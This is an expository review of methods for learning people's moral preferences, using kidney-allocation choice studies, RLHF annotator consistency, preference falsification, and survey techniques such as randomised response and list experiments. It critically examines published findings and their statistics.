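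This crude version relies on every answer being right. If Ana's true figure is 5 years and she answers the first question wrong, all the later questions will be between 7 and 12. Real methods handle wrong answers better, but they too base each question on earlier answers. Keswani and colleagues tested two of them. One asks about the pair closest to the line where the current model would switch from one patient to the other. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps track of many possible models and asks the question whose answer should best distinguish between them.

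They compared both methods with randomly chosen questions, using simulated people whose weights they knew. Active learning did better as long as the preferences stayed fixed and the model had the right form. They then introduced three kinds of problems.

Some simulated people changed their preferences partway through. In one version, they dropped every feature except the one that had mattered most to them. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method fell behind random questioning but overtook it within about ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, neither active method did better than random questioning for the rest of the run, and at times they did worse, because they were still choosing questions to suit the old preferences.

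Others used if-then rules, although the software fitted weights. In those cases, active learning was no better than random questioning when there were few features, and was sometimes worse. With many features, the Bayesian method had a slight advantage.

Finally, the researchers added noise. The Bayesian method kept its lead when they added the noise after the simulated person had compared the two patients, so that close calls sometimes went the wrong way, but in most cases it lost that lead when the weights varied from one question to the next. The distinction matters because real people give different answers to the same moral question on different days, and an investigator who sees only the answers may not know which kind of noise is responsible.

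The simulations show which conditions would make active learning fail, but not how common those conditions are among real people. Some of the problems have fixes, such as giving less weight to early answers if preferences usually settle later. But the investigator has to know in advance what kind of instability to expect in order to choose the right fix.

### What people say they do

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty members of the American public to find out how people make these decisions. The participants imagined serving on a hospital committee, chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their reasoning. Two of the pairs were the same for everybody and came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers. The participants split 14 to 6 on one of these pairs and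 12 to 8 on the other.

Half of the participants described thresholds or other non-linear ways of treating a feature. Some considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, as in the invented example of Ana. One reasoned that a child's suffering at losing a parent is so great that she didn't want to weigh one child against two. Others thought waiting time became important only after about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

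People also let the importance of one feature depend on another. Two said that dependants mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough that the dependants probably were too. Another put more weight on waiting time when the patients were similar in other respects. Several described something close to the standard model, giving each patient points and adding them up. Many said that assigning weights best matched their own strategy, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much.

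One participant ranked years of life first and said she would turn to dependants "only if the first factor is close". It sounds like an ordinary rule, but it can produce a circle. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than five years:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

A and B are close in years, so B wins on dependants. B and C are also close, so C wins on dependants. But A and C are eight years apart, so A wins on years. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these choices, because A would need a higher score than C, C a higher score than B, and B a higher score than A. Someone who follows the rule perfectly would therefore look inconsistent.

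Four of the twenty participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining themselves. One first said that working hours after the transplant shouldn't count, but then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of those six said more information about the patients might change their answers. The standard method doesn't account for these changes or this uncertainty, because it assumes that the preference existed before the questions began.

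Participants' own accounts of how they decide can be wrong, and some participants confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. But researchers can build the rules participants described into a model and test whether it predicts their choices better.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of how people choose which patient should get a kidney. The model first transforms each feature of a patient, for instance by turning the number of dependants into a yes or no, and the transformation can depend on another feature. It then adds up the results for each patient and compares the totals. The researchers tested it on the choices of 15 people in one study and 40 in another. It predicted about 90 per cent of choices in both studies, while logistic regression, the ordinary weighted-sum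 model, predicted 90 per cent in the first and 89 per cent in the second.

For one participant, the new model suggested that having any dependants mattered far more than how many, and that years of life counted only for patients with no dependants. Logistic regression found neither pattern, yet it predicted 76 per cent of that person's choices against 78 for the new model, a difference well within the variation between test runs. High accuracy is thus weak evidence that a model has captured how someone decides. The new model had a clearer advantage with simulated people who followed rules the researchers had written, predicting 89 per cent of choices against 85 for logistic regression. The researchers could check the thresholds the new model found against the true ones only for these simulated people.

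The version Cousins and colleagues fitted still gives each patient a single score, so it couldn't reproduce the circle among A, B and C either. Someone could design a more flexible model, but there is a limit to what even a perfect description of Ana's choices would reveal.

### What she wants and how she errs

Even if an investigator knew which patient Ana would pick in every possible pair, those choices would not determine what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

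Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is odd enough. Three explanations fit everything Ana does:

- She wants exactly what she chooses, every time, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of what she chooses, and gets it wrong every time.
- She wants nothing in particular, and her choices are just habits.

Nobody would take the last two explanations seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule them out. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Ana's choices. The three above contain very little else, so their programs are about as short as possible. A believable explanation would need a longer program, because it would also have to specify which of her choices are mistakes, which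 biases caused them and how strong those biases are. It would also take hardly any extra code to reverse both parts of a believable explanation, so that Ana wants the opposite and acts against what she wants.

The claims about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest. The paper offers only informal arguments for its conjecture that a believable account must be more complex. But the basic point, that behaviour alone is consistent with any set of wants, doesn't depend on either the assumption or the conjecture.

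Observation alone can't tell an investigator which explanation is right. The investigator also needs what the paper calls normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The Bradley-Terry model already includes one, that Ana's errors are random and happen mostly in close cases, so whatever she picks more often must be what she prefers. If she gave way to her colleagues every time a parent was involved, her errors would all point in the same direction, and the model would record them as a large weight on dependants.

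Other assumptions would give different results. An investigator could study Ana on tasks where her goal is known, see what mistakes she makes, and assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes with kidneys. Or the investigator could list the influences that count as distortions (Hausman includes conformity) and discount any choice they affected. People must share some assumptions of this kind, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. But Armstrong and Mindermann also point to evidence that such judgments vary between cultures and that people's assessments of their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

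Knowing how a person reached a decision can also help reveal their preferences. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a strong hand, but Bob has been playing so confidently that his may be stronger. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he will. She makes the same call in both cases, but if we could see that she had calculated her chances from the cards and called because they were good, we would conclude that she wanted the money. We would still have to assume that we had understood what each step in her thinking meant.

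### Asking for reasons

An investigator can't inspect Ana's reasoning like that, but can ask her about it. Participants interviewed by Keswani and colleagues gave several reasons for considering a patient's time on the waiting list. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgent need for a kidney. Others thought of the years of suffering on dialysis, or felt it was only fair to help those who had waited longest. A model fitted to each participant's choices might give waiting time the same weight for all of them.

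If we know which value led Ana to a choice, we can predict what she would do in cases where the possible reasons for it no longer support the same choice. One such case is a patient who has waited eight years but has stayed well throughout. The long wait should matter much less to Ana if she cares about suffering, but as much as before if she cares about fairness in the queue. The case also tests her explanation. If she says she cares about suffering but still favours the healthy patient because of the wait, her stated reason probably wasn't her actual reason.

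Interviews like these take a long time, but a language model could conduct many more of them than a researcher could. It could ask Ana why she chose as she did, state its guess about her reasons and let her correct it. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an experiment that combined part of such an exchange with ordinary choices. The 450 participants judged moral dilemmas in sessions that typically lasted about 14 minutes. A language model first found a small set of dimensions that people could describe in words, and the system used them to learn each participant's preferences. In one condition, the system then told participants what it had inferred about them on the three most important dimensions, and they affirmed or removed each inference.

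The researchers compared the dimensions with the same number of random ones to see whether the dimensions' meaning mattered, since having fewer dimensions can make learning easier whatever they mean. They also compared a model that used the verbal feedback with one that did not, to see whether the feedback added anything, and asked participants to rate the predictions. For these ratings, they favoured pairs that the participant had not seen before, and among those, pairs on which the two models disagreed. This is a much better test than overall accuracy because two very different accounts of a person can agree on most cases, as the kidney models did.

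However, ratings bring back the question of which standard to use. Suppose the system infers from Ana's choices that she counts obesity against a patient, and she removes the inference. The system may have been wrong, or she may not want to admit the leaning. She may also have the leaning but disapprove of it, in which case the model then reflects the preference she endorses but predicts her choices less accurately. Similarly, if she affirms that she cares about dependants, she may be agreeing because the description makes her sound kind, and being asked may have changed her view.

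Checking the corrected model against Ana's later choices would help with some of this, especially if she made them in private and in cases where the corrected and uncorrected models disagree. In *From Weights to Words*, each participant rated only two predictions, one from each model. With 450 participants, these ratings are enough to compare the two methods on average, but they can't confirm that either model is right about a particular person.

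## Why people answer the same moral question differently on different days

Checking a model against Ana's later choices makes sense only if she would answer the same question the same way again, and people often don't. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's *How stable are moral judgments*, a three-round study of sacrificial dilemmas, 8 to 20 per cent of participants changed sides when they saw a dilemma again (cited in Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024). What we can infer about a person's preference from such a change depends on what caused it.

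### Three ways to give unstable answers

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no view on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many of them seemed to have no opinion and to answer almost at random. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and reports that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that survey results can shift dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

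Other people have relevant views but no ready-made answer, so they construct a preference when asked, as Ana may have done on Monday. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often do this. The political scientist John Zaller had given a similar account of political opinions, in which a person has many considerations that pull in different directions and bases her answer on the few that happen to be on her mind.

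Suppose Ana has ten considerations about the two patients, six favouring L and four favouring the parent. Three come to mind at random, and she goes with the majority of them. She will choose L two times in three. But if a colleague has just mentioned two considerations that favour the parent, and Ana is still thinking about them, she will choose the parent whatever the third consideration is. The colleague has told her nothing new and may not have been trying to persuade her.

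Someone with a fixed preference can also answer differently on different days. Ana may always rank L higher but sometimes misread the form, or misjudge which patient is ahead when the two are close. The Bradley-Terry model assumes roughly this kind of error.

The three explanations make different predictions:

- If Ana has no view, her answers should look like coin flips and have little to do with her answers to similar questions.
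- If she constructs her preference, her answers should follow the wording, the order of the information and whatever she was talking about beforehand.
- If she has a fixed preference and makes random errors, she should usually give the same answer, with most of the exceptions in close cases. Rewording the question should make no consistent difference.

Repeating the question won't distinguish between the last two explanations. If nothing around her changes, Ana will choose L two times in three whether she samples her considerations or prefers L and errs a third of the time. The investigator has to change the wording or the setting to see a difference.

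### What a steady probability can produce

Suppose Ana has an 85 per cent chance of choosing L over the parent each time she answers, this week and next. The probability that she chooses L once and the parent once, in either order, is 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255. An investigator who asks her twice therefore has about a one in four chance of getting different answers, even though her preference stays the same.

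Researchers usually report response stability instead, which is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match the answer she gives most often. Over many answers, Ana's would be about 85 per cent. The measure can't fall below 50 per cent, and it overstates the consistency of people who have answered only a few times. Someone who answers six times, flipping a coin each time, will on average have a response stability of 66 per cent.

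People whose moral preferences really change can give answers that look much like Ana's. The table shows how often two of Ana's answers would differ if she answered twice in each of five sessions.

| What Ana does | Same session | Consecutive sessions | First and last sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an 85% chance of choosing L every time | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Wakes up favouring L on 85% of days and the parent on the rest, and sticks to it all day | 0% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
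| Starts out favouring L and switches to the parent for good between two of the sessions | 0% | 25% | 100% |

The three cases look almost the same across consecutive sessions, so to tell them apart the investigator has to compare answers within one session and between sessions that are far apart.

### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies in which people chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers analysed the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who answered at least half the questions.

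Three of the repeated pairs were designed to be easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and the second would gain 5. The first patient also had more dependants, had waited longer and was a healthier weight, and compared worse only on working hours. Response stability was about 99 per cent on the easy pairs and between 86 and 90 per cent on the pairs that divided people. (In the paper's abstract, the rate at which people changed their answers to controversial cases is given as 10 to 18 per cent, but in the results for individual pairs it ranges from 10 to 14.) Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

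Non-attitudes, where people have no real opinion and answer at random, can't explain much of this inconsistency. People who answered a question twenty times by flipping a coin would average about 59 per cent response stability, and nearly nine in ten of them would score below 70. In the second study, only eight or nine people scored below 70 on each hard pair, and between 15 and 23 gave the same answer every time.

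Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause either. In the second study, a window after each choice showed participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials on the repeated pairs, so accidental choices probably account for few of the changed answers. People also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one hard pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others.

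The best predictor of whether a person's answer would change was how close the two patients were in that person's view. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave each feature, then calculated the difference between the patients' total scores. On the hard pairs, participants with smaller differences gave less stable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between difference and stability. The number of features on which the patients differed mattered much less. The easy pair described above differed on five features, as did all three hard pairs in that study.

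Random error around a fixed preference would produce this pattern, but so, probably, would constructing a preference when asked, because when Ana's considerations were evenly balanced, her answer would depend most on what came to mind. Either way, the pattern is a problem for active learning, which seeks out the close cases where answers are least reliable.

### Whether people's models drift

To look for broader changes, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session's answers and checked how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice of patient. Models built with random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, agreed about 80 per cent of the time on average.

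That leaves a lot of disagreement, but some of it is model error, because a model fitted to 60 answers will make mistakes even if the person is perfectly consistent. To measure this error, the researchers simulated a person who always followed a strict rule. In the second study, the rule was to favour the longer wait, then turn to dependants if the waits were equal, and so on down the list. Models fitted to this simulated person's answers in different sessions agreed only about 88 per cent of the time. Models fitted to real people's answers agreed 7 to 9 percentage points less often, and the researchers took this as evidence that real people change how they decide.

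The gap may simply come from random errors in people's answers. The invented person never made an error, but real participants may make quite a few, and these make the fitted models less accurate. For a rough calculation, suppose that each model matches a person's fixed ranking on a share *a* of all pairs, and that the models' mistakes are independent. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on *a*² + (1 − *a*)² of pairs. This is about 89 per cent if *a* is 0.94, and 80 per cent if *a* is 0.885. Random errors could therefore produce the whole gap by lowering each model's accuracy by only five or six percentage points. A fairer comparison would use an invented person who follows a fixed rule but errs about as often as real people do.

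Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that models of different people agreed 73 to 75 per cent of the time, only about 6 points less than models of the same person. But they had fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, and models fitted to more data are less noisy. The comparison therefore probably understates how consistent each person is from session to session.

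Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with many more people. They analysed 404 participants who had completed at least three of five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Six pairs came back twice in every session. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and they did so more often when several features favoured each patient. (The paper's text at one point defines stability as the share of answers that depart from the usual choice, but its formula counts the answers that match.)

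Participants changed their answers more often when the two options scored nearly the same by the participant's own weights, when the model fitted to their answers spread its weight over more features, and when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. That conclusion seems premature, because random errors change answers more easily when the options are close, and noisy answers can make a fitted model spread its weight more widely.

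They also measured model stability, which compares the models fitted to two of a person's sessions and corrects for agreement by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, model stability is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. (The text calls this correlation positive, but the figure is negative, as it should be if disagreement increases with time.) If Ana always had an 85 per cent chance of choosing L, her answers would not produce this decline, so the decline is better evidence of change than the overall level of disagreement. But the effect is small, since time between sessions accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in how the pairs of sessions rank on model stability.

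### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants at the median of each kind of stability, which gave four groups:

| Answers | Models | People | How the fitted models developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started fairly simple and relied more and more on the most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Followed the same trend from a more complex start |
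| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, with large changes in their importance |

The researchers suggest that people in these groups change their preferences through different mechanisms. However, splitting participants at the median produces a stable half and an unstable half whatever the participants are like. The evidence that the last group kept changing the importance of features also has a problem. The measure is a running total of squared changes between sessions, so it can't go down. It would rise even for someone with a fixed preference if noise in her answers changed the fitted weights.

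The groups did differ in how well software could predict their choices. A neural network trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. With a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everybody's answers, the difference was 5 points. These differences matter for automating such decisions, but they don't show that preferences changed. If Ana chooses at random, with an 85 per cent chance of picking L, even a perfect model of her will be wrong about that pair 15 per cent of the time.

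More tellingly, predictions for the least stable group got worse over time. The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. For three of the four possible training sessions, the error rate rose significantly with the number of questions since training. The rise was modest, though. Their regression results imply that each doubling of the number of questions added 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points to the error rate.

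People's preferences probably did drift somewhat over these eight or so days, though their answers were also very noisy. The cause of the drift is harder to establish. Keswani and colleagues point out that people who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, or may have been working out what mattered to them. An investigator should discount the later answers if people were tired, but favor them over the earlier ones if people were forming a view.

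The study's data could help separate noise from change. Each repeated pair came up twice per session, so the researchers could compare how often people contradicted themselves within a session and between sessions, as in the table about Ana. If the two rates were the same, random error would be the likelier explanation. The paper doesn't report this comparison. Participants might also remember an answer from ten minutes earlier, which would complicate the comparison, although the shuffling should have made that less likely.

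### Unstable ratings in AI training

Developers of language models also rely on people's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people known as annotators rate or compare a model's responses. A second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers train the first model to do well by those predictions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of the annotators' responses may not express a preference at all, and they propose four tests of consistency:

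- Temporal consistency: does the annotator rate the same item similarly at different times?
- Framing consistency: does she rate it similarly if the wording changes but the meaning doesn't?
- Order consistency: does she prefer the same response when the two appear in the opposite order?
- Cross-item consistency: does she take a coherent position on different items that involve the same value?

They treat failures of temporal consistency as a sign of non-attitudes, and failures of framing consistency as a sign of constructed preferences.

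The researchers applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. One annotator saw the same exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In that exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot greeted the user and offered help. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Another four looked like mistakes, such as a high score for a chatbot that had only repeated the user's words, and one seemed to be a genuine but unsettled view.

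These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers started with answers they already knew to be inconsistent. The classification also depends heavily on their judgment of whether anyone could have a real preference about the content. Scores differed by an average of 36.5 points for the supposed non-attitudes and 33.1 for the constructed preferences, so the size of the difference would barely help to tell the two apart.

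The framing test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The researchers identified three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In about 17 per cent of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair were more than 30 points apart.

One pair asked how to override safety controls in a nuclear reactor, and the average rating was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other. The wording seems to have shifted ratings in one direction, as we would expect if people construct their judgments, unless they saw a difference in meaning that the researchers missed. Another pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app. For that pair, 22 per cent of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49. Random error would produce much the same pattern.

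Leaving out the less consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts, which is likely to be the paper's most quoted result. The figure comes from PluriHarms alone. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and counted a rating above 50 as a vote that the request was harmful. In an appendix, they report that the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators served on the panels, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. They don't explain there how these counts lead to 18.6 per cent.

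PluriHarms measured consistency differently from the kidney studies, because its annotators did not rate the same request twice. It grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in random selections of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who gave every privacy request a 60 would count as more consistent than someone who carefully separated trivial privacy requests from serious ones.

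The more consistent half of the annotators also rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases verdicts toward leniency. But people who regard a whole theme as dangerous will give less varied ratings within it, so a developer who removed the less consistent annotators might remove a point of view as well as noise. The researchers leave open whether this filtering would improve the trained model.

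### Stable answers and real preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a valid measurement. They have a good argument that it isn't sufficient. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give the same ratings every time, even though the researchers wanted to know whether the responses were emotionally supportive.

The 2025 kidney study suggests another way stable answers can mislead. Participants who finished all five sessions reported how strongly each feature had influenced them, and these reports matched their choices least well among the people with the most stable answers. That group claimed to have used more features than their choices reflected. The differences between the groups were only just significant. Some people may have given stable answers because they had settled on a shortcut, such as always favouring the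 patient with more years to gain, and stopped considering things they thought important. Constant social pressure could also keep answers stable, as when Ana gives the same false answer every day to hide her view from the same colleagues.

Consistency doesn't seem to be necessary for a real preference either. Ana may be indifferent between L and the parent, P, and pick whichever name she notices first. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, her way of deciding could be stable while her answers vary. Indifference (L ∼ P) is as real a ranking as a preference for L (L ≻ P), but a form that makes her choose a patient gives her no way to express it. Her answers will resemble those of someone who has never thought about who should get a kidney. Adding an option to draw lots would help to distinguish her from that person.

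She may also change her mind for a good reason. Suppose she answers twice in each of ten sessions. She picks L in the first five sessions, then learns that L's chance of success is much lower than she thought, and picks the parent in the last five. Her response stability is 50 per cent, which is the lowest possible score and lower than someone flipping a coin would get on average, even though she had a clear preference every day.

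An investigator who looked at the order of her answers could tell that she wasn't flipping a coin, because ten choices of L followed by ten of the parent would be very unlikely by chance. But the investigator couldn't tell from the order why she switched. She would have given the same sequence of answers if she had found out after the fifth session that her colleagues could see them.

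## Preferences people hide, and methods for uncovering them

If Ana switched to the parent because her colleagues could see her answers, her ranking did not change, and the investigator recorded an answer that didn't match it. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means responding to social pressure by publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) equates the private preference with the position a person would take in a secret ballot.

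Not every lie is preference falsification. A doctor who keeps a bad prognosis from a dying patient hides a fact, not a preference. If Ana tells the parent's family that she was on their side all along, she misstates her preference out of tact, to spare their feelings. If L's brother bribes her to argue for L, she lies for gain, not because she fears disapproval. (This distinction is less clear when the gain is a promotion from colleagues who like the views she expresses.) If she says nothing, she is censoring herself, which doesn't require pretence.

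Social desirability bias is an error in survey results caused by people adjusting their answers to look good. It affects reports of behaviour as well as preferences. In the first American National Election Study (1952), 74 per cent of respondents said they had voted, though official turnout was 63 per cent. Some of that gap may come from poor memory. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, prefer a broader term, sensitivity bias, because people also hide answers that could get them arrested or that they don't want to admit to themselves. They expect the bias only if the respondent has somebody in mind who could work out her answer, thinks she knows which answer that person wants, and expects to suffer for giving a different one. Ana's ward meeting meets all three conditions, while an anonymous form might meet none.

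Pluralistic ignorance is a mistaken belief that most other people disagree with one's own view. It can exist even when nobody lies. In 2020, researchers reported that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but greatly underestimated how many similar men agreed. Men who learned how many agreed were more likely to help their wives find jobs. Preference falsification can produce pluralistic ignorance, because people judge what others think partly by what others say.

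It is hard to say how common falsification is. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* reports interviews with 1,452 students at two American universities, 88 per cent of whom said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did to succeed socially or academically. But the interviewers asked whether students had *ever* done this, so the figure includes those who did it only once, and students may not have been fully honest with the interviewers either.

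### Reputation, candour and the outcome

In Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, a person deciding what to say weighs the outcome she wants, her reputation, and her discomfort at not speaking her mind. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, illustrates this with a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose someone wants the group to choose 30 and would feel best saying 30, but others would treat her best if she said 70. She will say 30 if she cares little about her reputation. She will say 70 if she can't affect the outcome and doesn't much mind being insincere. Most people will probably say something in between.

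Ana has only two patients to choose from, so she can't take a position in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would lose 5 units of reputation by speaking up for L and 3 units of self-respect by pretending to favour the parent. If her voice can't affect the decision, she pretends. But if she has a 10 per cent chance of changing the decision, and L getting the kidney is worth 30 units to her, speaking up gains her an expected 0.10 × 30 = 3 units. Together with the 3 units of self-respect she keeps, that outweighs the 5 units of reputation she loses, so she says what she thinks.

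Kuran's 1989 article is about revolutions, where one person's stand has almost no effect, so it leaves the outcome out:

V(*y*) = R(*y*) + N(*y* | *x*)

Here *x* is the private preference and *y* the public one. R is the value of being known to hold *y*, which grows with the number of people who publicly agree. N is the value of integrity, which shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. So the people with the strongest private views hold out longest. Kuran uses this to explain why some supporters of the Shah of Iran stayed loyal at great risk even after his fall, while others had already joined the opposition. On Ana's ward, it would mean that the colleagues who openly disagree with the majority have unusually strong views and don't represent everybody who disagrees.

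Rasmusen thinks the account leaves out important motives. Someone who hopes to influence a decision may exaggerate her view instead of hiding it. Informational influence may also change her view, but the 1989 model excludes this because it takes private preferences as given. In that model, any change in what people say must be a change in what they are willing to reveal.

### Five colleagues

Kuran's account implies that each person has a threshold. Granovetter (1978), a sociologist, used the idea to explain riots, in which the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so that some people will join only after many others have. Suppose Ana and four colleagues all privately favour L, and each will say so only after a certain number of the others have:

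| Colleague | Others who must speak up for L first |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1 |
| Ben | 1 |
| Carla | 2 |
| Dev | 3 |
| Eva | 4 |

Nobody is willing to go first, so at Tuesday's meeting all five say they favour the parent. Then Ana accepts a job elsewhere and stops worrying about what the ward thinks of her, so her threshold falls to 0. At the next meeting she speaks up for L. That is enough for Ben to do the same, and Carla, Dev and Eva follow in turn. All five now publicly favour L, though none of them has changed their private view.

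A visitor who attended both meetings would think that Ana had persuaded four people. Asking the four for their reasons might not correct this impression, because they have believed in L all along and would have good arguments for it. The result is also sensitive to small changes in thresholds. If Ben's threshold had been 2, Ana would have spoken alone, and the visitor would have seen one eccentric and four supporters of the parent. The same private views can therefore lead none, one or all five of them to support L in public.

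Kuran thinks something similar explains why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who would replace him, privately had doubts about toppling him as late as the spring of 1978. Hidden opposition would account for the surprise, but so would millions of people quickly changing their minds. To tell the two apart, someone would have had to measure private opinion before the revolution in a way that made it safe to answer honestly, and nobody had.

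### Randomised response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965. Suppose the sensitive statement is "Years of life gained should count for more than dependent children." Each member of staff spins a wheel that nobody else can see. With probability 0.7 the wheel shows her that statement, and with probability 0.3 it shows her the opposite, that years should *not* count for more. She says only whether she agrees with the statement she sees.

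Let π be the share of staff who hold the sensitive view. They say yes when they see the sensitive statement, and everyone else says yes when they see its opposite, so

share of yes answers = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π.

If 42 per cent say yes, then 0.4π = 0.12 and π = 0.30, so 30 per cent of the staff hold the view.

Ana's answer reveals little about her view. The 42 per cent of people who say yes consist of 21 per cent who hold the view (0.7 × 30) and 21 per cent who don't (0.3 × 70). If she says yes, the chance that she holds the view rises only from 30 to 50 per cent. If she says no, it falls to about 16 per cent. The investigator could learn her view by having her repeat the procedure fifty times, since she would say yes about 35 times if she held it and about 15 times if she didn't. But this would remove the protection that made her willing to answer.

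The method is also less precise than a direct question. With these probabilities, an investigator needs about seven times as many people to match the precision of a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The method also depends on people following the instructions. If one in ten staff distrust the wheel and say no whatever it shows, the share of yes answers falls from 42 to 37.8 per cent, and the estimate falls from 30 to 19.5 per cent.

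Researchers can seldom check such estimates because they rarely know the true answers. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, were able to check by asking people in Mississippi how they had voted in an anti-abortion referendum and comparing the answers with the official result. Direct questions significantly underestimated the vote against the measure. Indirect methods came much closer, and randomised response was among the least biased. But Allyson Holbrook and Jon Krosnick (2010) used randomised response to measure voter turnout and presented their results as evidence against the method's validity.

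Even the success in Mississippi supports only a limited conclusion, because a vote is a past act with an official count, and no such count exists for hospital staff who privately favour L.

### List experiments

In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list apply to them without saying which. After Kenya's 2007 election, interviewers read some people a list of four things that might have happened to them during the campaign, such as meeting a politician or seeing posters nearby. Others, chosen at random, heard the same list with a fifth item, "You received money from a party or politician."

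Blair and colleagues report that the 622 people who heard the short list counted 1,076 items in total, an average of 1.73, while the 653 who heard the longer list counted 1,263, an average of 1.93. Because the lists were assigned at random, the fifth item should account for the difference of 0.20, which implies that about 20 per cent had received money.

For a third group, the fifth item was having voted for a party or politician *because* of the money. Their average was 1.96, which implies that 23 per cent had done so. This is higher than the estimated share who received money, but the margin of error on each estimate, about ten points either way, could explain the discrepancy. When interviewers asked directly, the share who admitted receiving money was about the same as the list estimate, but the share who admitted that it had swayed their vote was clearly lower. People seem to have been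 ashamed of being influenced by the money but not of receiving it.

The list doesn't protect people to whom every item applies. Twelve people who heard the item about receiving money answered "five", so the interviewer knew they had taken it. Researchers try to avoid this by choosing items that rarely all apply to the same person.

The larger problem with list experiments is noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that, with 2,000 respondents and typical items, a list experiment's estimate has about 14 times the variance of a direct question's. The list experiment would need 28,000 respondents to match the direct question's precision. In a hospital with 200 staff, its standard error would be about 13 percentage points, too large to detect most changes after a discussion.

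They also compared list experiments with direct questions in 264 cases where researchers had predicted that people would overstate or understate something. The table shows the average difference for some of the topics, with positive numbers meaning that people claimed more when asked directly:

| Topic | Studies | Direct answers minus list estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | 19 | −8.4 |
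| Voting | 10 | +7 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +3.8 |
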